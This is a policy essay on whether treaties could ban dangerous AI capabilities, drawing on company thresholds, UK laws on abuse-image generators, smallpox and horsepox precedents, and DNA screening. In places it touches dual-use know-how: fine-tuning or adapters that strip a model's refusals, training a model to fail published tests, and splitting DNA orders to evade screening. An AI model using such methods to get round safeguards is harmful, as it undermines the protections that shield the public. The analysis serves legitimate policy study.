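Anthropic has found its thresholds hard to apply. In February 2026 it wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. In June it treated a new model, Mythos 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos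 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached this level "with the right tools and access", so the finding covers the harness as well as the model.

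OpenAI released the model two days later. It had delayed parts of the development and release to strengthen its safeguards, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop a task, and limited who could use the most advanced cyber abilities. But it planned to make Astra available within days to all subscribers on its main paid ChatGPT plans. Anthropic also deploys models that it treats as having reached CB-1, including Sonnet 5.5, with filters against chemical and biological misuse. Both companies require stronger protection when a model crosses these thresholds, and neither destroyed a model for crossing one.

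This difference in consequences affects how precise a definition has to be. If OpenAI has overestimated Astra, the result is mainly inconvenience. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Under a possession ban, the same mistake would force the owner to delete an expensive general model that many people use for other things. A company can add a filter on a suspicion, but governments would probably demand much better evidence before ordering a deletion.

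### A list, a score or a purpose

Lawyers could define the banned thing by listing models, by setting a test score or by asking what the model is for.

A list of banned models is the easiest definition to apply. Inspectors could identify a listed file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But changing even one weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned copy would not match, and neither would a distilled model. Listing models by name does not work well either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards. Listing only Mythos would leave the same weights legal as Fable, while listing the weights would ban a product on general sale.

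Lists also leave out any model that nobody has tested. The chemical treaty's schedules partly avoid this problem because they can cover a whole family of compounds by describing their shared structure. But nobody knows how to describe the pattern in a model's weights that makes it good at designing pathogens.

A ban defined by a test score would cover new models, altered copies and distilled models, provided that someone tested them. But the treaty would need to specify the test conditions. If it named a particular harness, a state could legally keep a model that did poorly with that harness and very well with another, as Astra does on ARC-AGI-3. If it counted the best result anyone achieved with any harness, an owner who had complied with the treaty could end up violating it because someone else wrote better harness software.

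Publishing the test questions would let a developer train a model to fail them, and questions about weapons might be dangerous to publish. If the treaty body kept the questions secret, states could not check their own compliance. The testers would also need guaranteed access to models. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says the public should not rely on its evaluation as formal oversight.

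A definition by purpose would follow the general-purpose criterion of the chemical treaty and ban any model that its holder keeps for use in weapons. It would need no score and would cover models that do not exist yet, and it should work fairly well for models built for one harmful use. It would leave out ordinary general models, whose developers have a lawful purpose and whose users have millions of different ones. The holder and eventual user of a stock of nerve agent are usually the same state, so one inquiry into intent covers both, but a company hosting a model may be innocent while a customer is planning a murder.

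The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calls for clear and measurable rules about what AI systems may do. One of its examples is that AI must not advise malicious people on weapons of mass destruction. The group concedes that this rule is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

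### Imperfect definitions in law

A lawyer might reply that these problems are common in law. A fixed blood-alcohol limit works even though two people at the same level may drive quite differently, because the police can measure the level and the limit is roughly right. Governments ban drugs by list and add new ones as chemists invent them. An AI treaty could also combine the definitions, as the chemical weapons treaty combines its schedules with a criterion of purpose. A model with a high test score could be presumed banned unless its owner showed otherwise, and a technical committee could update the tests and the list every few months.

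Companies already work in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI concluded more than three weeks later that it had. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, ideally to outside bodies that judge whether the argument is good enough. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show whether a model has passed a threshold.

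Anthropic also updates its definitions. In May 2026 it revised CB-2. The earlier version referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. A company can make such a change by itself, but in a treaty rival governments would have to agree on it, and each would know which of its own models the new wording made illegal.

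The reply is a good answer to the complaint that the definitions are vague at the edges, but it helps less with deciding where to put the line. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, so even a clearly defined ban at that level would outlaw products that people use every day. A ban at CB-2 would spare most of them for now, but Anthropic finds its own judgement becoming less clear at that level.

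A presumption is fair only if the accused can rebut it. A driver who disputes a breath test, for example, can give a blood sample. The owner of a strong general model would have to show that no prompt, harness or user could bring out the banned ability, and no test can show that. The presumption would therefore amount to a ban on all sufficiently strong general models. The treaty could instead accept good safeguards as a rebuttal, but it would then regulate how states and companies hold a dangerous capability rather than ban them from holding it.

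## Are models built for harm easier to ban than general models?

A dangerous capability is hard to define mainly because it appears in general models, which people hold for lawful reasons. Some people, however, build AI models for a purpose that is always criminal. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which the British Parliament passed in April 2026, makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, hold or supply an AI model built to generate child sexual abuse images. Possessing the model is a crime even if the holder has never generated an image.

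### The British ban

British law already prohibited making, holding and sharing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but not the models that produce them. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders were fine-tuning off-the-shelf models to make these images and selling the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and reports abuse images, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before, based on the percentage increase given in the factsheet.

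The offence covers anyone who makes or adapts a "thing" for creating these images or "facilitating" their creation, and anyone who possesses, supplies or offers to supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in that way. A thing can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the ban applies to a file of weights, the software around it and a website whose customers never download the model. Hosted access does not fit easily under the word "transfer" in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parliament avoided that problem by treating the service as a banned thing.

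The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A generator made for this purpose is illegal even if its output is unconvincing. Prosecutors do not have to show how well the model works, so they need no test harness, score or pass mark.

People can easily acquire a file by accident, and several defences allow for this. An accused person has a defence if they prove that someone sent them the generator unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Other defences protect the intelligence services, Ofcom (which regulates online services), and people preventing or investigating crime. An internet company commits no offence by merely carrying the data, or by storing a customer's file if it promptly removes the file on learning what it is.

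The ban had not taken effect by late August 2026. The Act became law on 29 April, but section 72 applies only from a date that a minister sets by regulation. Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice set the dates for their own versions. The law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. Section 72 was not among them, and the official online text still marked it "prospective" in August. Courts had therefore had no chance to interpret it.

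### Permission to test

A developer that tests whether its image model can produce abuse images risks breaking the law, because a successful test creates an illegal image. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported in November 2025 that technology companies and child safety charities would be able to check models before release. Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allow the government to authorise testers and give them a defence. The government has had the power to create this defence since 29 June 2026, but testers are protected only once it makes the regulations. It can attach conditions to authorisations, charge fees for them and withdraw them.

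Authorised testers may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and whether it "may be used" to do so. Parliament evidently expected that some models could produce these images even though nobody had built them for that purpose.

A weapons treaty would need a similar exemption for defensive research. Britain's approach of approving particular people and activities suits AI better than the Chemical Weapons Convention's approach of permitting small quantities. An approved tester could still leak a model, but the government can make security a condition of approval.

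### Which models does the wording cover?

A general image model that someone could misuse seems to fall outside section 72. The offence requires that someone made or adapted the model for creating abuse images, and the ability to create them is not enough. The government agrees, saying in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically for abuse. A court need not follow the factsheet, but the wording of the Act supports this reading.

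This leaves a gap that Parliament probably accepted knowingly. Someone who downloads an ordinary image model and plans to make abuse images with it does not seem to possess anything banned. They commit an offence under section 72 if they adapt the model, and under older law if they make an image.

Some cases will be harder to decide. People remove the safety filters from image models for various reasons, including to make lawful adult images, and it may not be clear from the altered file why someone did so. Training data can also be misleading. In 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset that developers had used to train popular image models. Those models may have learned partly from abuse images, but nobody had built them to produce more. A prosecutor would need evidence of purpose from outside the model, such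 as the owner's messages, the choice of training images or an advertisement.

By contrast, section 99 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, bans making, adapting and supplying tools that generate fake intimate images of people, but not possessing them. A government summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* calls these "nudification tools". The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the tool for this use. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years.

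Consent probably explains the difference. An adult can agree to let someone create an intimate image of them, so a tool that makes such images could have lawful users. A child abuse image has no lawful use outside narrow exceptions such as police work. The same is true of a tool built only to make such images, so Parliament could ban possession of it without depriving the public of anything useful.

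Few weapons-related abilities are as easy to separate from lawful ones as the ability Section 72 covers. Chemists study toxic substances to treat poisoning, and security teams write attacks on their own software to find flaws. Section 72 is therefore a good precedent for banning models with no legitimate users, but a weak one for banning most models that worry arms-control experts.

Parliament acted even though such models are easy to copy. Britain already banned the possession of written advice on abusing children, and the Act extends that offence to advice on making abuse images with AI. Possession bans can be useful even if most copies remain hidden. Police who are already investigating a suspect may find the model on a seized computer, along with images that show its purpose, and the prospect of prison may deter others. A state that gives up a weapon, however, needs to be confident that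 its rivals have not kept a copy.

The Act also shows how hard it is to search for files directly. It lets border officers scan a traveller's device for abuse images if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. The scan takes about 15 seconds but finds only images already in a police database. A similar search for models would miss any that police had not yet catalogued.

### Hacking tools

Lawful and criminal users often need the same hacking tools. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires parties to criminalise making, selling or distributing programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers. The drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought this would be too hard to prove. They also rejected a rule that covered every tool a criminal might use. They compromised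 on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

The treaty criminalises possession much more narrowly than section 72 does. Holding a hacking tool is a crime under Article 6 only if the holder intends it to be used for an offence, and a party may also require possession of several such items. The article does not apply to the authorised testing or protection of computer systems, and parties may opt out of most of it.

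Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, covers any "article", including a program or data. It does not define a hacking tool, and liability depends on what the accused intended or believed. A person commits an offence by making, adapting or supplying an article intending that someone use it for a computer crime, by supplying one believing that such use is likely, or by obtaining one to commit such a crime or to supply it for one. Merely keeping a hacking tool is not an offence under this section.

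The rule about likely misuse worries people who publish security software, since a stranger may well misuse it. The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, advises its lawyers to consider what the tool does and how much thought the supplier gave to its users, such as whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. OpenAI drew a similar distinction when it limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users.

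A program written only to steal passwords would be fairly easy to ban under any of these rules. Astra would be harder to ban, because OpenAI sells it mainly for ordinary work and could plausibly deny that it designed the model "primarily" for crime. When a tool has more lawful users, lawmakers have generally restricted possession less and relied more on evidence about the individual.

### A theory of which weapons states can limit

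Treaties between states face a related problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on verifying AI agreements, draws on a theory that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published in 2023. They argue that a technology's civilian uses affect arms control in two ways.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, how armies deploy it and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version into a weapon. If military and civilian activity are hard to tell apart, other states need closer inspections to detect cheating.

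The other is integration, meaning how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who visit a site to check on one weapon may learn about other forces or commercial secrets. This risk grows as the technology spreads, so states become less willing to let inspectors in. States can often cope with one of these problems, but they struggle when a technology both requires close inspection and is too sensitive to inspect.

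Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies. The table gives examples of what they found.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits were relatively easy to check | Warships: states agreed limits between the world wars without inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits needed intrusive inspections, which states accepted | Cyber weapons and drones: no agreed limits |

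Long-range missiles show that military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos while still launching space rockets from well-known open sites. American intelligence could now distinguish them, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the talks that produced missile limits.

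General AI models are hard to restrict on both counts. The same weights can serve an office worker and a military planner, so switching from civilian to military use may take only a new prompt or harness. The models are also spreading through offices, laboratories and armed forces, and an inspector with full access could learn a company's most valuable secrets or even copy the weights. Vaynman and Volpe group military AI with cyber weapons and expect attempts to limit it to fail.

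Daley is slightly more hopeful about the computing clusters that train the largest models. He places them between missiles, which states could count from a distance, and biotechnology, where the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. A cluster is large and uses a lot of power, but its owner may also use it for permitted research or intelligence work. However, his argument is about the chips, and someone can copy a finished model to a hard drive and take it elsewhere.

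A model built only for harm is easier to ban on the integration criterion, because no lawful industry depends on it. It is less clear whether outsiders can distinguish it from other models. Its weights look like any other file of numbers, but its development may leave distinctive evidence, such as a collection of abuse images or orders to build a weapon. Criminals who sell such models also have to advertise them to buyers. A government building a secret military model does not need to advertise it and can classify the records, so treaty inspectors may never see the kind of evidence that would convict a criminal.

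Vaynman and Volpe's theory has limits. It relies on their own classification of the technologies, and states also have other reasons to make or refuse agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception to their pattern, since modern biotechnology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They argue that the treaty still supports their theory, because major verification problems left it flawed. Their work is also about rivalry between states, while much of the worry about AI concerns individuals. But the theory explains well why even a clear definition based on purpose may be difficult to enforce between governments.

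### Specialised models in biology and chemistry

Models for biology and chemistry are often narrow but not built for harm. Some predict the shape of a protein, while others suggest new drug molecules or learn patterns in DNA. They typically cannot do general tasks such as writing an essay, so banning them would disrupt far fewer people than banning a general model, but those people would include developers of medicines and vaccines.

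In 2022, Urbina and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem by altering a drug-discovery model to generate toxic molecules. They worked at a small company that used AI to look for medicines and ran the experiment for a Swiss conference on new technologies and weapons. The altered model produced its list of toxic molecules in less than six hours. The researchers later wrote that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again.

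Under wording like section 72's, the original model would have been legal because the company made it to find medicines. The altered version is harder to classify because the researchers adapted it to look for poisons, but did so to warn people about the danger. They would probably have needed a defence like the one for authorised testers. Someone with worse motives could make much the same change and produce a similar model.

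A rule based on a narrow model's abilities would not require proof of motive, and those abilities may be easier to test than a general model's because a narrow model does fewer things. But a good score would not necessarily indicate a weapon, since the measured ability is often the reason people want the model. For example, a model that predicts how a virus may change could help a vaccine team prepare.

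Some developers have tried to leave dangerous knowledge out of their models. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This makes the model less useful for both designing and studying such viruses. Because Evo 2 is an open-weight model, others can train it further on the omitted genomes.

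Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of chemical and nuclear technology suggests a more modest approach. Chemical weapons have few military roles even though the chemical industry is enormous, and governments agreed to inspections after negotiating protections for trade secrets. Specialised biological models have fairly few serious users, many of them in universities and drug companies. Governments could require those users to register, restrict the most worrying models to approved laboratories and inspect how the weights are stored. This would be much harder with general models, which many millions of people use. A narrow model is therefore easier to license than a general one, but it is easier to ban only if its purpose is clearly harmful.

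### A small addition to a lawful model

Someone can also combine a general model with a small harmful part. A common method of fine-tuning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021 as low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. If W is one grid of weights in the original model, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA.

B and A are much smaller grids that a computer multiplies to get a correction with the same dimensions as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4 per cent as many. People can share the correction as a separate file, but it does nothing without the original model.

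Under the British wording, an addition made for generating abuse images would be illegal, while the general model would stay legal. The addition is "information in electronic form", and it facilitates the creation of such images even though it cannot produce one by itself. An owner could comply by deleting the small file and keeping the large one. If someone had merged the addition into the original weights, the merged model would be full-size and could still do ordinary work. The owner would have to delete it, but could download a clean copy of the original if the developer had published one.

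This works less well for weapons. An addition that improves a model's knowledge of virology could help someone develop a vaccine or a pathogen, and its maker might not know which. An addition that removes refusals could help a safety tester or a poisoner. Nobody could tell from the file alone what its maker wanted in either case.

Most of the ability would also remain in the original model. Anyone who kept that model and the training data could repeat the addition, probably with far less computing power than it took to train the original. This is tolerable for the police, who can prosecute anyone who does it, but it is a serious weakness in a treaty because a state could obey the ban for years and then break it within days.

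A strong enough general model may be dangerous without being adapted for harm. Astra and Mythos 5 are both general models, and their developers treat them as having crossed danger thresholds. A ban on models "made or adapted" for harm would probably leave both legal.

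## What did the synthesis of horsepox show about banning agents that can be rebuilt?

A possession ban assumes that states no longer have a weapon once they have destroyed it, which isn't true if someone can rebuild it from published information. For example, very few laboratories may hold variola, the virus that causes smallpox, but anyone can look up its genetic sequence. In 2016 a Canadian team told the World Health Organization (WHO) that it had rebuilt a closely related virus, horsepox, from DNA it had ordered from a company.

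### Two laboratories and a public sequence

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Since the early 1980s, only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk, have held the live virus with WHO's approval. The Biological Weapons Convention allows this because the research is peaceful. WHO has a mandate to inspect every two years, and its team visited the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026.

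Even this short list of holdings was once incomplete. A WHO report on a meeting in October 2014 describes forgotten vials, some containing live virus, found in another American laboratory.

Governments originally meant to destroy the last stocks as well. To prepare, scientists sequenced several strains, partly so that research could continue without the virus, and published complete sequences by the mid-1990s. The variola genome is about 186,000 letters long, so its sequence would fit in a short book. As long as nobody could turn a sequence back into a virus, destroying the samples would still have eliminated the agent.

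By 2014 some experts doubted that this was still true. According to The Scientist's *Researchers*, Inger Damon of the CDC and two colleagues argued that synthetic biology and the published sequences had made recreating variola more feasible, so more vaccine research was necessary. An expert group that WHO convened in 2015 concluded that cheap, widely available DNA synthesis had increased the risk of smallpox returning. The possibility of rebuilding the virus thus weakened the case for destroying it, because destruction would achieve less and scientists had a new reason to keep samples for work on defences. In 2024 the World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, endorsed keeping the virus for research. The Assembly plans to review the matter in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

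### Horsepox from ordered DNA

Horsepox had apparently died out in nature. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, rebuilt it with Seth Lederman, who ran an American drug company and hoped to use it as a safer smallpox vaccine. The team bought pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier and assembled them into an infectious virus.

The reported cost and duration are consistent across sources. *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus 2018* (Berger, 2024) says the team told WHO's advisory committee that it had needed six months and only $100,000. An NPR report on Michigan Public's website (2018) says that the team had its virus by the summer of 2016 and that about $100,000 paid for the DNA. That figure does not seem to include salaries, an equipped laboratory or the years the virologists had already spent working with poxviruses, so a newcomer would need far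 more.

The project may have been unnecessary for its stated purpose. Lederman told NPR that he would not have been interested in synthesising horsepox if he had known he could get a natural sample, and it later emerged that one may have been available.

The team broke no ban on smallpox, because horsepox is a different virus. This is a weakness in any rule that covers a single agent, because people can lawfully develop and publish a method using a harmless relative, and that method may also work on the banned agent. Governments seem to have learned of the project only when the team told WHO about it.

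Destroying the smallpox stocks in Atlanta and Novosibirsk would still prevent theft or accidental release from those laboratories, and it would deny an attacker the easiest way to get the virus. But a sufficiently skilled laboratory could in principle make the virus again, so destruction would no longer be permanent. A possession ban would then depend on deterring or detecting people who try to rebuild it.

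### How much depended on skill

The team published its work in *PLOS One* on 19 January 2018. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, responded the next day in Pandora Report with *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018). He thought the research crossed a "red line" because variola and horsepox are so similar that the techniques would apply directly to variola. He also worried that laboratories would begin to synthesise poxviruses routinely, which would spread the necessary skills.

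Koblentz did not think the benefits justified synthesizing horsepox. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, he judges the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine to be weak and the business case weaker still. Lederman responded to such criticism by saying that the team had been mindful of the implications and had followed all applicable Canadian regulations. He admitted that they might have spent less time on the implications than people would expect, because they had thought the experiment was so unlikely to work. Noyce and Evans later argued that attempts to hold back new technology have a poor record, and that governments should regulate what people make with it.

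The most important disagreement for a possession ban was about skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017) concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments were technically challenging and would remain so even after the team published its work, which would limit misuse by some kinds of people. Members of the same group later wrote in Nautilus that they did not think the horsepox work would substantially increase the risks, particularly from inexperienced people.

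According to WHO's record of the 2016 meeting, however, the work had not required exceptional biochemical knowledge or skill, or much money or time. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on WHO's committee, disagreed about the skill, saying that the paper described things he would not have known how to do.

These views are easier to reconcile because the paper's usefulness depends on the reader's skill. A poxvirus laboratory probably already had most of what it needed, while an untrained person would fail even with the paper. Publication makes the most difference to experts in neighbouring fields, such as Endy. A reassuring judgement about amateurs therefore has little bearing on governments, which can hire specialists.

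Some people expect AI to supply the missing skill, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues it gave untrained people little measurable help with laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of tacit skill was not the only thing holding the participants back. Some of the barrier may have come from mistakes that better models will not make, but the trial does not show how much of it would remain.

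### A fifth of the genome, or 85 per cent

Two rules on smallpox define what people may hold by the share of its genetic sequence.

The older idea is WHO's limit on how much of the smallpox genome a laboratory may hold. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reports that WHO's advisory committee proposed letting laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to 20 per cent of the genome, and that some researchers found the proposal controversial. WHO adopted that limit, so no institution except the two approved laboratories may hold more than a fifth of the genome, about 37,000 letters, and nobody may synthesise all of it. These are recommendations, so they bind a laboratory only if its government writes them into law.

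The ceiling is workable because the danger comes from the whole genome, and laboratories can do useful work with small parts of it. They can study one gene or develop a diagnostic test with a fragment that could never cause smallpox. The ceiling depends on stopping laboratories from pooling their fragments, so WHO also restricts passing them on.

The other rule is section 175c of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law that Congress passed in 2004. It bans anyone from knowingly making, acquiring, transferring, possessing or using variola virus without permission from the health secretary. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused meant to hurt anyone. The minimum sentence is 25 years in prison, rising to 30 years if the person uses the virus or threatens to use it, and to life if someone dies.

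The statute defines variola virus as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of variola major (the deadlier form) that contains more than 85 per cent of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor. Because poxviruses resemble one another closely, officials soon asked the Department of Justice whether the law also covered natural relatives such as cowpox and vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. If it did, vaccine makers could face decades in prison.

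The department's lawyers concluded that it did not. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* explains that the law covers only viruses that cause smallpox and viruses that people produce from variola major or its components. The percentage therefore matters only for a virus with the right origin. By the same reasoning, the American ban would not cover the Canadian horsepox, however similar its genome is to variola's, because the team did not derive it from variola.

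Both rules give governments grounds to act against someone who tries to rebuild the virus, but neither makes rebuilding it harder. A percentage threshold lets a court decide whether a sample is covered without waiting to see whether it makes anyone ill.

### Checking orders for DNA

Governments cannot withdraw the published sequence, so they have turned to screening by the companies that make DNA. A supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This screening controls inputs and does not depend on finding hidden stocks.

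Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s. More than twenty years after the poliovirus work, Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA company, still described the arrangement as "largely an honor system". In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he points out that screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

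The United States made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an executive order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out what has changed:

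- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked.
- The machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

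The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills in Congress could close that gap. The Senate version would direct the commerce secretary to require screening by gene synthesis companies, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) listed the House version as still in committee. On 12 November NTI was still urging Congress to combine and pass the two bills.

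Other governments are moving towards screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares the American policy with initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law. It is unclear whether either had made screening legally binding by November 2026. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

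Screening has technical limits too. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the November policy, Wang (2026) quotes several American biosecurity experts who welcome the policy with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks it will make misuse harder, but an attacker could still divide an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, or ways of altering a pathogen that do not start with synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospitals, which help against any outbreak.

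Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, who fund work on screening, aim to have more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening by 2030. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), they acknowledge that advances in DNA assembly and AI may make screening less robust than they had hoped.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting mandatory screening, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed in June 2026. AI companies have an interest in screening because it puts the burden on DNA suppliers and doesn't restrict AI models, but leaders of DNA companies also signed.

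### How close is a model to a banned one?

Publishing how to train an AI model resembles publishing a virus's sequence, because someone can then make a new one even if every existing copy is destroyed. The resemblance is loose, since a sequence specifies the virus exactly, while a training paper usually leaves out much of the data and many of the settings. Someone who follows the paper will get different weights, possibly with similar abilities. Publishing the weights goes further, because a downloaded model is more like a live sample of a virus than like its sequence.

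A legal definition like the American one, based on a percentage of the original, would be hard to write for weights. A high share of matching letters in the genomes of closely related viruses is a useful, though imperfect, sign of shared biology. A computer can also compare two files of weights number by number, but the result may mean very little.

One reason is that the same model can have many different-looking files. Suppose a small part of a model turns an input x into the output

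W₂ f(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights and f is a simple function that the computer applies to each number separately. Someone could shuffle the rows of W₁ and then shuffle the columns of W₂ to match. If P is the grid that does the shuffling and Pᵀ is the grid that undoes it, then

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x).

Shuffling the numbers in a model's file can leave its output identical for every input, yet a number-by-number comparison with the original might find almost no resemblance. An inspector could probably undo a simple shuffle. But a distilled model may differ from the original in size and layout, leaving no matching positions to compare.

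The opposite error is also possible, because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while changing its weights very little. Two almost identical files may therefore differ greatly in what they will help a user do. A treaty would need a measure of how close a set of weights is to a banned one, and there seems to be no accepted measure of this kind.

The part of the American definition about origin would transfer better to AI. A law could ban any model derived from a listed one, and investigators can sometimes find evidence that one model descends from another. Such a law would cover many fine-tuned copies but not a model that another developer had trained independently, just as the word "derivative" leaves out natural relatives of variola.

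Biology is becoming more like AI in this respect. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles a known threat. In early October, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the earlier American framework would soon require suppliers to look for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences, but that the promised guidance on how to do so had not appeared. The policy that replaced that framework in November makes NIST responsible for maintaining both the list of sequences and the method for identifying them. American rules on risky research changed in a similar way in July, when a new policy replaced oversight based on a list of pathogens with oversight based on the possible consequences of the work (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Regulators who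 judge biological work by what it could do will face some of the same problems as those who try to define an AI capability.

### Where smallpox is the easier case

Someone who has the variola sequence still needs DNA, a laboratory and practical experience to make the virus, whereas someone who has copied a model's weights can run it with a suitable computer and fairly common technical skills. Training a large model from scratch takes more tacit skill, because engineers learn from experience how to keep thousands of chips working together and how to rescue a failing training run. But many companies employ such engineers, much of their knowledge is already in shared software, and the cost of matching an existing model tends to fall.

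A DNA supplier can also check what it is being asked to make before shipping it, because the order specifies the sequence. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer uses, but usually not what the resulting model will be able to do, which even the developer may not know.

The smallpox virus also has very few legitimate users. Two laboratories are enough for research on the live virus, and other scientists can do most of their work with fragments. There is no commercial market for the virus, so almost anyone who tried to rebuild it would attract suspicion. No government is known to have rebuilt it since 2018. Strong general AI models, by contrast, are among the most valuable products in the world. A company might rebuild a banned model while developing its next product, and the two activities would look much alike.

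## How fast does a banned AI capability become cheap to reproduce?

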